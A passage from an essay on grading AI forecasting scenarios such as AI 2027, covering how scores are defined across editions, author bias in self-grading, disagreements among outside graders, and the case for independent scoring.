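The Office takes the opposite approach with the British scores, defining them relative to AI at the time of writing. A capability score of 1 in 2026 may therefore describe more powerful AI than a 3 did in 2023, so Open Frontier's drop from 3 to 1 does not show that the Office now expects weaker AI in that scenario. A description of particular tasks, such as running a company's accounts for a month without help, would keep its meaning from one edition to the next.

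AI 2027 offers a simple way to update a scenario without rewriting it. The team has left the story as it was in April 2025, apart from added notes, and publishes its changing forecasts separately. Readers can compare events with the original and also see what the team thinks now. But more people know the story than the updates, so the notes need to be on the story's own page.

### Who should do the grading?

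Authors know best what they meant by a prediction, but they have a reputation to protect. The AI Futures Project acknowledged in August that its members might have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views when they chose numbers for their model. They tried to choose the numbers before seeing the model's results, although Lifland had seen results from a simpler version before choosing some of his.

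Readers also found problems with the February grading. One asked why the team had rated its description of a fictional AI model as mostly correct when the team's own graph implied that such a model would need a far longer time horizon than any real model had. Another pointed out that companies were releasing their best models to the public much sooner than in the story. One of the authors agreed and said he had forgotten to mention it.

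Outsiders also sometimes disagree with one another. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that the predictions for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September. Five months of the scenario had therefore taken about six months, or 83 percent of the predicted pace. But these were the easiest predictions to verify, and the check covered a shorter period than the February grading. Todd, who scored many forecasts in October 2026, considered AI 2027 one of the most accurate.

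Published rules make such differences easier to understand. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own forecasts since 2018 and found 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a success rate of 48 percent, or 57 percent with half credit for partial hits. The verdicts are public, so anyone can dispute them. But a forecaster can also score well by making easy predictions, so the record is more informative if other people forecast the same questions.

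The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, ran a survey of this kind for 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses the answers. The AI Futures Project helped write the analysis, so it was not fully independent. Respondents predicted a score of 88 percent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, and the actual score was 81 percent, so AI 2027's overestimate on that test was common among forecasters.

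A scenario's author could give its predictions and scoring rules to an outside grader on the day of publication. The author could still explain what an unclear prediction meant, but the grader would decide whether it had come true and would publish the result even if the author had lost interest in the scenario.
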